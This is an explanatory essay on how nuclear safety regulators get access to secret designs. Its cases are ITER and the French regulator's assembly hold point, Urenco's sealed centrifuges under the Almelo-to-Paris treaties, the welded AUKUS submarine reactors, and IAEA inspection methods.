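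If the ITER Organization misuses the information and causes damage, it must pay compensation. This promise is useful, but the members fund the organization, so Japan would presumably help to compensate its own company. Damage would also be difficult to prove, because a competitor that has learned a recipe can claim to have developed it independently. The clause mentions only misuse by the ITER Organization and doesn't specify who pays if one of the organization's contractors or the regulator leaks the recipe.

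### Whether the exception reaches the French regulator

Article 4.2.3 gives the ITER Organization only a right to use confidential information. It mentions regulatory authorities as the source of the requirement, but not as recipients. It also omits the right to grant sub-licences, which the preceding article gives the ITER Organization for background property that is not confidential. A supplier could therefore argue that the ITER Organization may study the confidential information and tell the regulator its conclusions, but may not hand over the information itself.

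That reading is possible but would largely defeat the purpose of the clause. The regulator asks for information to check the operator's reasoning, so it needs to see the basis for the operator's conclusions. Using information "for safety … as required by regulatory authorities" most naturally includes putting it in the safety file that the regulator reads. The confidentiality arrangement could settle the point by naming the regulator as a permitted reader. A careful supplier would want this, with conditions on who reads the file and what the regulator may publish. The limits on publication matter in France because the regulator posts its follow-up letters to the operator online after every inspection.

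The regulator's own power comes from Article 14 of the treaty, which requires the ITER Organization to observe French law on nuclear safety, radiation protection and licensing. The organization has the usual immunities of an international body, but under Article 12(4) they do not reduce this duty. The other six members cannot remove the duty by vote, because any Council decision on Article 14 needs Euratom's agreement. If the ITER Organization has a document that French law entitles the regulator to see, it must produce it.

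Export control law may prevent disclosure even when the safety exception applies. Under Article 20(5), the treaty does not require a member to transfer equipment or technology contrary to its national export control law. This overrides the safety exception because the annex is part of the treaty. If Japan's export law prohibited sending the polymer recipe to France, Japan could withhold it without breaching the treaty.

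Article 20(5) excuses the member, but the ITER Organization still has to satisfy French law. The regulator could refuse to let it use the seal. The organization would then have to buy another seal, show by testing that the original is safe whatever it contains, or change the design so that a failed seal would not matter. The treaty provides for consultation and mediation, and for arbitration only if both sides agree, so nobody can force Japan to grant an export licence. But a component Japan had paid for would sit unused, possibly holding up the whole project.

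No published dispute has tested how these articles fit together, and the best-known safety conflict at ITER was about something else.

### The vacuum vessel and the regulator's refusal

The vacuum vessel is the first barrier between the radioactive material and the outside world. Workers must weld its nine sectors together in the reactor pit with specially built automatic tools, and the welds are hard to undo. The French nuclear safety regulator, the Autorité de sûreté nucléaire (ASN), therefore made the start of assembly a hold point, a stage that the operator may not begin without its consent.

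The ITER Organization asked for that consent on 1 February 2021. On 25 January 2022 ASN refused, in a letter titled ASN's *Demande d'engagement de l'assemblage des équipements du tokamak à l'intérieur du cryostat* (2022), and gave seven reasons:

- The number of neutrons that ITER expected over the machine's life exceeded the maximum assumed in its design.
- Its maps of radiation levels did not show that it could keep workers' exposure under control.
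- It had not finished designing the radiation shielding, which is heavy enough to affect the structure that supports the reactor.
- It was very unsure how much radioactive material an accident could set loose.
- Its model of the building left out recent changes in weight, as well as known damage. The concrete slab under the reactor had come away from some of its earthquake bearings.
- The same model left out a very severe earthquake and some combinations of loads.
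- The first two vessel sectors on site had the wrong dimensions, so the planned methods of welding them and inspecting the welds might not work.

ASN asked for a complete new file and recommended first doing a thorough design review that included some outside experts. In the meantime, it urged the organization to avoid any hard-to-reverse work on the defective sectors.

In *Tokamak assembly hold point* (2022), Perrier, the organization's head of safety, presented the letter as part of a normal process, wrote that it had not affected the assembly schedule, and described the errors in the sectors as "limited dimensional nonconformities". In May 2022 the organization lowered the first module into the pit without welding it to anything.

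Manufacturers had welded four segments together to make each D-shaped sector, and the heat had distorted the steel. Nuclear Engineering International reported that the deviations exceeded the specified limit and changed the shape of the edges where sectors meet. The automatic welding tools could not have reached or followed those edges properly.

The organization had hoped to repair the first sector in the pit, but inspectors then found another defect. Corrosion had cracked the cooling pipes welded to some of the heat shield's silver-coated panels. The shield protects the magnets, which work at minus 269 degrees Celsius, from the warmer vessel. Pietro Barabaschi, the organization's director-general, said the module had to come out so that workers could reach the pipes (World Nuclear News' *Defects found in two key components of ITER's tokamak*). They lifted it out in 2023, though nobody had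 designed the lifting tools for that operation (World Nuclear News' *ITER component removed for repairs*).

To repair a sector, workers add weld metal to its edges and machine them to the right shape. By the end of 2025 they had repaired every sector delivered since 2022. They planned to correct one of the two remaining European sectors at the factory and the other partly there and partly on site. The pipe repairs lasted from 2023 to July 2026, according to the ITER Organization's *Tokamak assembly* (2026).

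### Whether secrecy played any part

There is no sign that a member's secrecy caused the defects or the refusal. ASN's first six reasons concerned the ITER Organization's own design and calculations. The seventh concerned a fault on the outside of the steel, which anyone with measuring equipment could find. The organization found it and ASN knew of it, and nothing in ASN's letter suggests that a supplier refused to explain its work.

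The first two sectors, both from Korea, needed their edges repaired, and so did the European sectors. Because manufacturers on two continents had the same trouble, the cause was probably the extreme difficulty of welding something so large to such a tight tolerance, rather than a manufacturing problem that one member had hidden.

The public learned of the defects late. According to the American Nuclear Society's *ITER leaders outline plan for component repairs and replacements* (2023), the defects were first detected more than a year before January 2023 and announced in late November 2022. Perrier had mentioned the sectors' dimensions in February, but gave little idea of the repairs to come. The organization was slow to publicize bad news, a common failing that has little to do with national compartments.

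ASN's letter would not necessarily have revealed a problem with secrecy. ASN deals with the ITER Organization, not with the Korean or Indian manufacturer. If a manufacturer had withheld a calculation, ASN would have seen only a gap in the organization's file, and could not have told from the gap whether the missing document was secret, late or nonexistent. The errors in the model of the building are the most likely to reflect such a gap, since many suppliers' components contribute to the weight. But ASN attributed those errors to design changes that the organization itself had made, some in the preceding months.

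The main lesson of the case concerns quality control and documentation. Even a full right to Korean know-how would not have corrected the sectors' shape. Earlier measurement at the factory, and a rule against shipping a sector before someone had decided how to correct it, might have saved years of work on site. The measurements would also have been easier to get than the know-how, because a company usually guards a list of dimensions less closely than its welding method.

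### The 2024 schedule and its costs

In June 2024 the ITER Organization announced a new plan, under which fusion of deuterium alone would begin in 2035. The previous plan had called for a first plasma, the hot gas in which fusion takes place, in 2025, but no fusion at that stage. The repairs were only one reason for the change. The pandemic had also delayed work, and the organization redesigned the experiments and replaced the beryllium on the vessel's inner wall with tungsten, which removes most of the danger from beryllium, a toxic metal.

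In October 2025, the European Court of Auditors warned that Europe's share would cost about €25.8 billion, €4.2 billion more than previously estimated (Feore, 2026, *Brussels bets on fusion power in race for potential €2 trillion global market*). That figure covers Europe's whole contribution, so it does not show how much the defects cost. In-kind supply makes any total for ITER uncertain because each agency pays its manufacturers from its own budget and does not have to charge the others what a component actually cost. Members know which components their partners delivered but may not know how much they spent on them.

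### ASNR's position in 2025 and 2026

In January 2025 ASN merged with the institute that had provided its technical expertise, to form the Autorité de sûreté nucléaire et de radioprotection (ASNR). The hold point has stayed in force. In its report on 2025, ASNR stated that assembly of the vessel could begin only with its authorization and that the ITER Organization planned to apply in 2026. The ITER Organization had told ASNR that it could not yet make a conclusive safety case for the machine's whole life. It proposed instead to make the case in stages, using what it learned in one phase of operation to justify the next.

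Barabaschi (2025) wrote that the project had re-established trust with the regulator. ASNR's assessment was less favourable. It found that the organization had not finished changing how it manages safety and supervises contractors, needed to keep better records of safety-related work, and was not paying enough attention to the effects of its many design changes. A regulated organization has reason to describe the relationship favourably, so ASNR's account is more reliable, although it does not contradict the claim that relations have improved.

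In April 2026 ASNR agreed to stop treating the vessel as nuclear pressure equipment, a category designed for reactors in which water pressure is the main load on the steel. In ITER's vessel, magnetic forces matter far more. ASNR's *Avis d'expertise n° 2025-00128 du 16 décembre 2025* (2025) records that the regulator's experts checked this against the ITER Organization's design file, so ASNR does see design calculations as well as summaries. But this is weak evidence about trade secrets, because the ITER Organization defined the vessel and the file was its own.

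The vessel remains under ASNR's supervision, according to Nuclear News' *ITER vacuum vessel exempted from fission-based regulation* (2026). ASNR's *Décision nº 2026-DC-042* (2026) attaches several conditions. Within a year the organization must list the safety requirements for each part of the vessel. It must also set a limit on defects in the welds between sectors, strict enough to prevent a sudden break. An approved inspection body must check the manufacture and installation of the parts concerned, including any repairs.

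That last condition may reassure suppliers, since an inspection body does not build fusion reactors. But the ITER Organization appoints the body and decides what it checks and how often, so ASNR still depends on the operator's judgement. ASNR also noted that much of the vessel will be hard to inspect once it is in service. For those parts, factory records and a few accessible areas that serve as samples will have to replace direct inspection, and nobody will be able to take measurements that a manufacturer missed.

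ASNR also relies on the operator to inspect foreign factories. All five of ASNR's own inspections in 2025 were at the ITER site. The operator's auditors examined all seven Domestic Agencies that year. They visited the agencies in China, the United States, Japan and Korea, and audited the Russian, European and Indian agencies remotely. They also remotely inspected the Russian agency's work on vessel ports. Russia has kept its role in the project despite EU sanctions (Euronews' *Europe has cut ties with Russia* (2026)). An auditor on a video call can read the documents a factory shows, but will not walk through the plant and notice something unexpected, as Segrè did at Oak Ridge.

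Records can also be false. In December 2025, ASNR's inspectors looked into a suspected fraud that the organization had detected in the manufacture of supports important for safety. The licence in Article 4.2.3 does not protect against false records, because it entitles the organization to use the supplier's documentation but does not ensure that the documentation is accurate.

Europe's last vessel sector reached the site by October 2026 (World Nuclear News' *Europe delivers final ITER vacuum vessel sector* (2026)). In late November workers lowered the seventh module between two others, with less than five centimetres to spare on each side, according to Voltgrid News' *ITER Installs 7th of 9 Tokamak Modules in 1,400-Tonne Lift* (2026). The last two are due in the first half of 2027. Modules can be positioned without the consent that welding requires, but each one in the pit makes a refusal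 more expensive. ASNR can still refuse, and the organization did lift a module out in 2023, although that module had no neighbours.

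## Sealed nuclear machines and the regulators who must license them

The ITER Organization may use a supplier's confidential information when it needs that information to run the reactor. A company that enriches uranium in Europe may run thousands of centrifuges without any such right, but its national regulator must still decide whether the plant is safe.

### Why a centrifuge is hard to license

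A gas centrifuge spins a thin cylinder, called a rotor, very fast inside a sealed casing. The rotor holds uranium hexafluoride gas. The spinning pushes the slightly heavier molecules, which contain uranium-238, towards the wall, so the gas nearer the middle contains a little more uranium-235. One machine separates very little, so operators connect thousands in cascades, in which each stage passes richer gas to the next.

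Most nuclear power stations need uranium with 3 to 5 per cent uranium-235, while a bomb needs about 90 per cent. The same kind of machine can produce both. Companies measure the effort of enrichment in separative work units. Urenco, which has British, Dutch and German owners, could supply 16.9 million units a year by the end of 2012, according to *Would Urenco's Sale Pose a Proliferation Risk?* (Hibbs and Rengifo, 2013). By a common estimate, one simple bomb takes about 5,000 units. A hidden plant with one three-thousandth of Urenco's capacity could therefore make enough enriched uranium for a bomb every year.

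This is why governments hide the centrifuge design even from the firms that use it. The Enrichment Technology Company (ETC) holds the design and makes the machines. Urenco and its French competitor Areva, whose fuel business is now called Orano, each own half of ETC and run plants that use its centrifuges, but in principle neither can see the technology inside them. Hibbs and Rengifo call the plants black boxes with a few "gray" areas, where ETC has shared some design information with the people who assemble the machines and with safety regulators. In the United States, it shared this information with a few people at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the civil nuclear regulator, and at Urenco's American subsidiary.

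A regulator can judge some of the hazards from outside the machine. Escaping uranium hexafluoride reacts with moisture in the air to form a toxic acid, and enriched uranium can start a chain reaction, which was the hazard at Oak Ridge. The regulator can assess most of both risks from the pipes, tanks and quantities of material. Assessing the risk from a broken rotor requires knowing the rotor's energy, which the casing must be able to absorb. For a thin spinning cylinder, this energy is roughly *E* = ½*mv*², where *m* is its mass and *v* is the speed of its wall. Anyone who knows the energy and mass used in the safety calculation can work out the speed, a design secret that strongly affects how well the machine separates uranium.

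The regulator could instead ask for a test showing that the casing holds when a rotor breaks. It would have to know that the test rotor was spinning at least as fast as the rotors in the plant, or trust someone who knew. International inspectors who visit centrifuge halls avoid much of this problem because they need to know what the plant produces, not how a rotor fails.

### What Khan took from the Netherlands

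In 1972 Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, joined an Amsterdam laboratory that was a subcontractor to the Dutch centrifuge programme. In the autumn of 1974 he spent about two weeks at the plant in Almelo, helping to translate German centrifuge documents into Dutch. He left for Pakistan at the end of 1975 with design information and the names of the companies that supplied parts, and soon took charge of an enrichment programme there. Hibbs and Rengifo trace the stolen technology to secret programmes in Pakistan, Libya and Iran, and add that Iraqi agents also stole centrifuge technology.

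Translating the documents gave Khan a plausible need to know, so he did not have to break in. The German documents leaked through a Dutch subcontractor, which meant that Germany lost a secret without any bad faith by the Dutch government.

The list of suppliers was valuable because it saved Pakistan from having to find out who could make such unusual parts. Safety regulators routinely ask for similar lists to check the quality of materials and manufacturing. A contributing state may therefore want to protect documents that look like ordinary paperwork to the reviewer.

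But Khan was not a regulator, so the theft is weak evidence against showing designs to one. Building a centrifuge requires hundreds of engineers and technicians to know parts of its design. Adding a few reviewers, whom their governments have vetted and whose reading is recorded, increases the risk much less than employing another subcontractor.

### The treaties from Almelo to Paris

The governments have supervised the technology through four treaties, each of which brought in a new partner or a new place.

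| Agreement | Governments | What it made possible |
|---|---|---|
| Almelo, 4 March 1970 | Britain, West Germany, Netherlands | Urenco and its plants in the three countries |
| Washington, 24 July 1992 | The same three and the United States | A Urenco plant at Eunice, New Mexico, which opened in 2010 |
| Cardiff, 12 July 2005 | Britain, Germany, Netherlands, France | Joint ownership of ETC by Urenco and Areva |
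| Paris, 24 February 2011 | The Cardiff four and the United States | Further American plants with ETC centrifuges |

The Almelo treaty commits the three governments to promoting joint companies that use centrifuges commercially, according to a Urenco presentation in the German Lobbyregister. It also set up a Joint Committee, in which the three governments must agree unanimously on matters such as a sale of Urenco's shares.

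The *Agreement regarding Collaboration in Centrifuge Technology* (UK Government, 2007), signed in Cardiff, had to let Urenco and Areva share one supplier, ETC, although it notes that they meant to keep competing to sell enrichment. It requires each government to ensure that ETC's shareholders, present or future, do not gain access to classified information by owning shares. Hibbs and Rengifo write that shareholders may obtain only the information they need to operate their plants safely. The two accounts are compatible because Urenco is both an owner and an operator, and only an operator can argue that it needs to know about the machines.

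ETC's owners have to withhold information too. The European Commission required them to keep their commercial data from ETC's managers to protect competition. The Dutch state, which holds a third of Urenco, told parliament that as a shareholder it did not see the company's contracts (Tweede Kamer).

A Quadripartite Committee, with one representative from each government, supervises ETC. Its decisions must be unanimous, so each government has a veto. The committee rules on classification and on any transfer of the technology outside the four countries, and ETC must carry out its directives. The agreement forbids a state to lower the classification of what it receives without the consent of the state of origin. Nationals of other countries may not see anything classified CONFIDENTIAL or above unless the committee agrees.

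The Treaty of Cardiff has no provision for nuclear safety regulators. An official of the Dutch regulator can qualify for access as a cleared Dutch national with a need to know, which may be enough for a plant in the Netherlands. An American official could not qualify this way, so a plant in the United States needed a separate agreement.

### The regulator as first recipient

If ETC has to send the United States a classified drawing of a centrifuge casing for a new plant, the drawing goes first to the NRC under the Paris agreement, published in the Dutch *Tractatenblad* (2011), unless the governments agree otherwise. It travels by diplomatic bag, approved encryption or another secure method accepted by the governments.

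The NRC gives the drawing an American classification and must protect it at least as well as the Europeans do. To remove that classification or lower it below its European equivalent, the NRC needs the consent of the Quadripartite Agency, which acts for the four governments' security agencies.

An American engineer who wants to read the drawing needs a U.S. government clearance at the corresponding level, no lower than CONFIDENTIAL, and access approval from either the NRC or the Quadripartite Agency. The suppliers therefore do not vet each American reader, but they know which agency is responsible for approving access.

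The agreement also bars the US government from using the drawing for any purpose outside the agreement without the written consent of all four suppliers. The Department of Energy could not, for example, use the NRC's copy to improve an American centrifuge. Information that the NRC receives for licensing gets the same protection as an American company's trade secrets. If the United States expects to lose the legal power to protect that information, the NRC must tell the Europeans immediately. These duties continue after the agreement ends, for as long as the technology remains under American control.

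If the drawing leaks in the United States, the NRC must report the loss without delay, but only American authorities can prosecute. The agreement provides for consultation about disputes but not arbitration. The suppliers are relying on the American government's own strong interest in keeping centrifuge designs secret.

Sending the data to the regulator first is considerably better than sending them through the operator. French regulators can't tell whether a gap in ITER's file reflects secrecy or an omission, whereas the NRC receives the classified material and can ask about a missing page. This route also means that a competitor running the plant never has to handle that material.

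The four governments promise the information and assistance that American authorities need to protect the secrets properly, but they make no equivalent promise about information for a safety review. The NRC is therefore not entitled to everything it might want, even though it is the first to receive the data. Its real power comes from American licensing law, because an applicant that cannot satisfy the NRC may not build or run the plant.

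The arrangement also makes one agency responsible for both keeping the design secret and judging its danger. These duties could conflict if the NRC found a fault it could describe only in classified terms, because the people working beside the machines might need to know about it, as the Oak Ridge staff did in 1944.

### Secrets that the plant itself produces

A running centrifuge plant generates new data, such as how often machines fail. Much of this is "restricted data" under the American Atomic Energy Act, even though the machines are European. An annex to the Paris agreement allows ETC and its owners to see such data only if the content is already familiar to them from their plants elsewhere. It works as follows:

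1. The four governments, through ETC, write a Technology Guide for the plant. It describes the classified data they expect, including ranges of performance, types of defect and the rarest incidents at similar plants. The US government must accept it.
2. Before any data go to European nationals, an American citizen whom the NRC has approved compares them with the guide.
3. Data outside the expected range go to the US government. If it thinks they may be new, it consults the Europeans without revealing the data, so that they can try to show that they already knew.
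4. The NRC audits a broad random sample of what the plant has passed on, each year or at some other interval.

If the data turn out to be new, the Europeans cannot be given them. The two sides then have to find a way to screen out similar data, or the United States must negotiate a further agreement allowing their release.

This is awkward for safety. If rotors at the American plant started breaking in a new way, the annex would keep the details from ETC's designers because the failure was new, even though they are best placed to explain it and may have supplied the same rotors to Germany. Unlike ITER's treaty, the annex makes no exception for danger. Its drafters considered new data a remote possibility, and they admitted that the presence of ETC's support staff at the plant would limit the screening. Those staff might well see a broken rotor before anyone had classified it.

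The Technology Guide could still be very useful to a regulator because it requires the supplier to list, before the plant opens, how its machines have gone wrong elsewhere. The governments wanted this list to keep American secrets within the United States, but a safety reviewer would ask for much the same one.

### The plant Areva did not build

Areva wanted the Paris agreement for its planned Eagle Rock plant, near Idaho Falls. The NRC licensed the plant in October 2011. Areva put the project on hold within months, and Hibbs and Rengifo described construction as still pending two years later. Areva never built the plant. Its successor, Orano, has since proposed a centrifuge plant at Oak Ridge, which would come under the agreement if it used ETC's machines.

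The agreement excludes Eunice, which remains under the Washington treaty. In June 2026 Urenco announced a new plant on its American site that will raise production there by nearly 50 per cent, according to its *Half Year 2026 Unaudited Financial Results* (2026). That plant will probably also fall under the Washington treaty, although the exclusion mentions only one facility.

No operating plant has therefore tested the Paris rules on who receives what. The better evidence comes from Eunice, where the NRC licensed centrifuges after ETC had shown design information to a few NRC staff. The case shows that suppliers will accept such a review when a large market depends on it, but not how much of the design the staff saw or whether they wanted to see more.

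### Britain's request for military enrichment

States that contribute technology worry about how partners will use it, as well as about leaks. In November 2024 the British government said it was exploring how to resume making reactor fuel for defence (UK Parliament, *Defence Nuclear Enterprise*, 2024). On 29 June 2026 Urenco announced that Britain had formally asked for its help (International Panel on Fissile Materials, *United Kingdom asks Urenco to support its military enrichment program*).

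British submarines use weapons-grade uranium as fuel. Britain stopped producing highly enriched uranium for military use in 1962 and has relied on the United States for it. The United States ended production in 1992 and now draws on existing stocks.

The panel's reading of the treaties suggests that the request would not breach an old promise, even though Urenco is known as a civil company. Almelo forbids the joint company to make weapons-grade uranium for nuclear weapons, and submarine fuel is not a weapon. It restricts the use of centrifuges outside the partnership only when the purpose is commercial. Cardiff adds no limit on British military use. The panel therefore expects Britain to build a separate plant with ETC's machines.

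The Dutch foreign minister went further in a letter to parliament on the day of the announcement. Berendsen (2026) wrote in *Brief van de minister van Buitenlandse Zaken* that when the partners founded Urenco, Britain had reserved the right to use the company's technology for national defence, and that Urenco was obliged to cooperate. The panel could not tell whether anyone had documented that reservation at the time.

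The other governments could still obstruct the plan. The Treaty of Cardiff guarantees Urenco and Areva the centrifuges they need, but this would not cover a British military plant, and the Netherlands, Germany and France could each press the ETC shareholder they influence to vote against supplying one. The panel thinks this unlikely. France already uses ETC centrifuges to enrich uranium for its naval reactors, and the Dutch cabinet has welcomed Britain's aim. Germany had not commented publicly when the panel wrote.

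The United States accepted a stricter rule than Britain did. The Paris agreement lets it use ETC's technology only for "peaceful, non-explosive purposes", a phrase that would normally exclude fuel for warships. A state that objects to a particular use should therefore name it in the treaty. If it relies on a general understanding that the project is civil, a partner with a new need can read the text closely decades later and conclude that the use is allowed.

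### Reactors that Australia may not open

The reactors that Australia is to receive are more tightly sealed. They are for the nuclear-powered submarines that Britain and the United States are helping it acquire under AUKUS, a security partnership announced in 2021. An agreement in force from February 2022 allowed the two countries to share only information with Australia, according to the Congressional Research Service's *AUKUS Nuclear Cooperation* (2024). Its replacement, signed in August 2024 and in force since 17 January 2025, also allows them to transfer reactors (Congressional Research Service, 2026).

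The *Agreement for Cooperation related to Naval Nuclear Propulsion* (UK Government, 2024) provides for the sale of reactor fuel inside "complete, welded Power Units". Australia may not alter the nuclear material in form or content without written consent from both suppliers. Since the fuel should last for the submarine's whole life, nobody in Australia should ever need to open the reactor. The weld makes the uranium harder to steal and hides the design of the fuel.

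The agreement allows the governments to share propulsion data for regulation, among other purposes, and the Australian Submarine Agency's *AUKUS Agreement for Cooperation Related to Naval Nuclear Propulsion* (2024) mentions Australia's capacity to regulate the technology as one of the plan's aims. But the suppliers are not required to share, and the originating government must first decide that doing so poses no unreasonable risk to its defence.

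The United States may be the originating government for some information about the British reactor in an Australian-built submarine. Britain and the United States have exchanged naval reactor technology since 1958, and the agreement treats whichever of the two first supplied a piece of information as its originator. An Australian official who asks the British government about the reactor could therefore have to wait for the American government before getting an answer.

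Under the liability terms, neither supplier guarantees that its information is accurate or complete. Australia must also compensate both suppliers for nuclear losses connected with the equipment they transfer, including losses that arise from its design. Australia therefore bears the cost of design errors it may have had no opportunity to find. The agreement allows the governments to arrange "appropriate visibility of activities" so that Australia can manage these risks, but does not require them to.

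### What Australia's new regulator can obtain

The *Australian Naval Nuclear Power Safety Act 2024* created a separate regulator for the submarines, and the regulator began work in late 2025. Anyone who builds, maintains or operates a submarine, or handles its radioactive material, must hold a licence from the regulator or work under someone else's. Only government bodies and others connected with the Commonwealth of Australia, such as its contractors, may hold a licence.

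The regulator can demand further information from applicants, and its inspectors can ask questions and require documents. Inspectors can enter Australian submarines and the two designated zones, around the HMAS Stirling naval base and the Osborne shipyard. Piper Alderman's *The Australian Naval Nuclear Power Safety Bill 2023 (Cth)* notes that they can also search, seize evidence and prohibit work, although some powers require consent or a warrant. They must consider security as well as safety when deciding whether to use these powers.

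They have no power to enter foreign naval vessels, including American submarines visiting Stirling, even though the Act regulates work on such submarines within the zone.

These powers are broad inside Australia, but a licence holder cannot hand over a reactor drawing it has never received. The NRC gets centrifuge data directly from the suppliers, while the Australian regulator depends on what the UK and US governments have chosen to release to Australia. No published provision entitles it to the design file, the fuel test results or the original safety assessment. It may have obtained some of these in confidence, but the public record does not establish how much.

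The regulator will probably lean heavily on British and American assessments of the reactor itself. A government statement published by AIDN, an Australian defence industry network, describes the regulatory framework as drawing on more than 70 years of practice in the two countries. It also gets technical support from the national radiation protection agency, ARPANSA, whose experience is with civil facilities. A country that has never run a nuclear power station cannot quickly find people who can check a naval reactor's design from first principles.

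The regulator belongs to the defence portfolio, according to Naval News' *AUKUS*, so the ministry that wants the submarines is also responsible for the body that licenses them. The Act makes the regulator independent of the armed forces' chain of command, so an admiral cannot order it to approve a reactor. The Act also allows the minister to give the regulator directions and provides for exemptions from its requirements. Britain and the United States cannot formally overrule the regulator, but either can decline to answer its questions.

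### Trusting the supplier's regulator

There is a good case for relying on the country that designed a sealed machine, because its experts have the drawings, test results and decades of operating records. A second team with less experience could repeat their work badly, and every extra reader adds some risk of a leak. If Australia had to re-examine the reactor core before accepting it, the review could take years and might find nothing.

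However, the supplier's experts are not always independent. In the United States, Naval Reactors, the organization that designs naval reactors, also regulates their safety. It asks the NRC to review new designs, but the NRC does not license them. Britain's naval nuclear regulator belongs to the defence ministry. Both countries have operated nuclear submarines for decades without a reactor accident that harmed the public. This record is strong evidence of safety in their own fleets, but weaker evidence for a reactor in a new fleet with new crews and dockyards.

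Reliance therefore makes most sense for properties that stay the same wherever the machine goes, such as the strength of the fuel or the behaviour of the core. The receiving country has to judge for itself whatever depends on local conditions. Australian reviewers know better than American ones how close people live to Osborne and how quickly a local crew can restore cooling from the shore. To make those judgments, they need some figures about the sealed reactor, including how much heat the core gives off after shutdown and what it could release in an accident, but they do not need to know how the fuel was made.

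Even these figures can be sensitive, since the heat from a core gives some indication of its power and so of the submarine's speed. A few cleared reviewers could receive them on the terms the NRC accepted for centrifuges. They should also see the supplier's original assessment and its assumptions, not just the final certificate. A reviewer who knows what water temperature or maintenance interval the designers assumed can notice when it is wrong for Australia.

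The NRC obtained its access partly because Urenco and Areva wanted to sell enrichment in America, and the United States already had centrifuge secrets to protect. Australia is in a weaker position because only two friendly governments might supply the reactors it wants, and both need them for their own navies. But the 2024 agreement leaves the terms of each sale to later written deals, so Australia can still ask for those terms to include access for its regulator.

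## Checking a component without learning how it works

A regulator that cannot get the drawings of a sealed machine may still check something about it from outside. Arms control inspectors have worked this way for decades because the owners of the plants and weapons they inspect will not show them the designs. Their methods range from walking through a plant, which reveals a good deal, to comparing two warheads in a way that should reveal only whether they match.

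### Unannounced visits to centrifuge halls

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries without nuclear weapons do not turn civil uranium into bombs. At an enrichment plant, it can weigh and sample the uranium going in and out. To rule out secret production of weapons-grade uranium, its inspectors also want to see the hall where the centrifuges spin. In an interview published by PNNL, an American national laboratory, a former agency official recalled that inspectors who asked to enter the plant at Almelo were refused.

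That refusal led to the Hexapartite Safeguards Project, which began in November 1980. Its members were the six countries with centrifuge technology (the United States, Japan, Australia, Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands) and the inspectorates of the IAEA and Euratom. They wanted checks that worked, protected sensitive information and did not overburden the operator, according to Menzel's *Safeguards Approach for Gas Centrifuge Type Enrichment Plants*.

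The three governments behind Urenco could not agree among themselves. Using released government files, Walker (2017) found in *The Hexapartite Safeguards Project* that by late 1981 Britain and West Germany feared the Dutch would make their own deal with the IAEA over the joint plant at Almelo. A country that hosts a joint plant can give inspectors access to its partners' technology as well as its own.

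In *Selection of Potential IAEA Inspection Strategies Involving Cascade Access* (1981), the American team of Gordon, Stewart and colleagues reduced 290 combinations of instrument, location and purpose to ten strategies. In one, inspectors would rely mainly on radiation detectors on the roof. In another, they would carry instruments through the hall every week or month. The team rejected having a plant employee carry a camera for the inspectors, because the employee could film the wrong place or item.

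On 4 February 1983 the project settled on limited-frequency unannounced access. An inspector may ask to enter the hall at any time, including during a routine inspection, and the operator must open it within two hours. *Use of Mailbox Approach, Video Surveillance, and Short-Notice Random Inspections* (Boyer, Gordon and Jo, 2006) gives the expected number of inspections for a plant with a capacity of up to about 1,000 tonnes of separative work a year, roughly a seventeenth of Urenco's capacity in 2012. Inspectors would enter the hall 4 to 12 times a year and inspect the rest of the plant 12 to 15 times.

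In practice they have entered 4 to 14 times a year, according to *Safeguards Guidance Document for Designers of Commercial Nuclear Facilities* (Durst, McGinnis and colleagues, 2009). Some countries do not admit them at night or at weekends.

Inside, the inspectors check whether the plant is making highly enriched uranium, which the IAEA defines as 20 per cent uranium-235 or more. They look for cascades connected in series and for places where uranium could enter or leave unrecorded. Reference photographs help them notice changes in the pipes. Because the photographs are sensitive, they stay at the plant in a container sealed by both the IAEA and the national authority.

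The inspectors may also hold a radiation detector against a pipe. According to *Gamma techniques for IAEA (International Atomic Energy Agency) safeguards*, this shows only whether the enrichment is below 20 per cent. Since 1996, inspectors have also wiped surfaces to collect stray particles, which can reveal higher enrichment in the past.

Operators may hide much of their technology from inspectors, who do not need to see rotors, bearings or other internal parts. The casing conceals these parts anyway. Operators can also cover the displays that show process conditions, and they rarely allow surveillance cameras in the hall. The IAEA's *International Safeguards in the Design of Enrichment Plants* suggests fixed inspection routes that let inspectors see the pipes they need to check but not the proprietary equipment. It allows curtains and covers only where keeping inspectors out of a location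 would not protect the secret well enough.

An inspector who finds nothing wrong during a visit can conclude that the hall was not producing highly enriched uranium and that nobody had visibly rearranged it to do so. But an operator could still, for example, bring in unrecorded natural uranium, enrich it to the plant's normal level and send it to a secret plant for further enrichment. The 1983 approach had no specific measure against this, partly because the participants disagreed about whether inspectors should look for undeclared material.

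The IAEA later adopted a remedy. The operator files daily declarations in a tamper-resistant computer known as a mailbox, and inspectors arrive at random to compare them with the plant. Boyer, Gordon and Jo worked out how many visits this would take at a 1,000-tonne plant whose operator had understated its capacity by 20 per cent. The hidden capacity would need 19 days to produce low-enriched uranium containing 75 kilograms of uranium-235, the amount the IAEA aims to detect. Leaving out the annual stocktaking, the operator has 351 days on which to cheat, so the chance of catching it in *r* random visits is

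*P* = 1 − (1 − 19/351)^*r*

Thirteen visits bring the probability of detection, *P*, to just over 50 per cent, the IAEA's goal for low-enriched uranium. An operator who cheated once would therefore have almost an even chance of escaping detection, but would probably be caught if the cheating continued year after year.

Larger plants are harder to check. *Defining the Needs for Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants Advanced Safeguards* (Boyer, Erpenbeck and colleagues, 2010) assumes that an operator can account for its uranium to within 0.2 per cent. At a 6,000-tonne plant, the resulting uncertainty is about 150 kilograms of uranium-235 a year, twice the amount the IAEA wants to detect.

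Inspectors may also arrive too late. In a 4,000-tonne plant with eight units, the operator could rearrange one unit to make weapons-grade uranium and feed it from the other seven. *Timely Verification at Large-scale Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants* (Goldston, Walker and Glaser, 2016) estimates that this would yield enough for about 12 bombs a month, once the operator had changed the pipes. The operator could explain the drop in normal output by reporting the unit as closed for maintenance. If inspectors enter the plant only four times a year, the work might be over before their next visit. The paper suggests that remotely monitored seals on the pipes, and sensors for the gas that escapes when someone cuts into a pipe, could alert the IAEA to send an inspector.

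### Managed access

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has to cover every kind of chemical site, so its drafters could not agree in advance on a list of secrets for each plant. They relied on managed access, under which the host may hide agreed details as long as the inspectors can still answer their question.

The Chemical Weapons Convention's strictest use of managed access is the challenge inspection, which one member state requests because it suspects another of violating the treaty. The host gets at least 12 hours' notice before the team arrives in the country, and must let the team into the site within 108 hours of its arrival. That limit is much longer than the two hours for a centrifuge hall, but inspectors can watch the site's exits while they wait.

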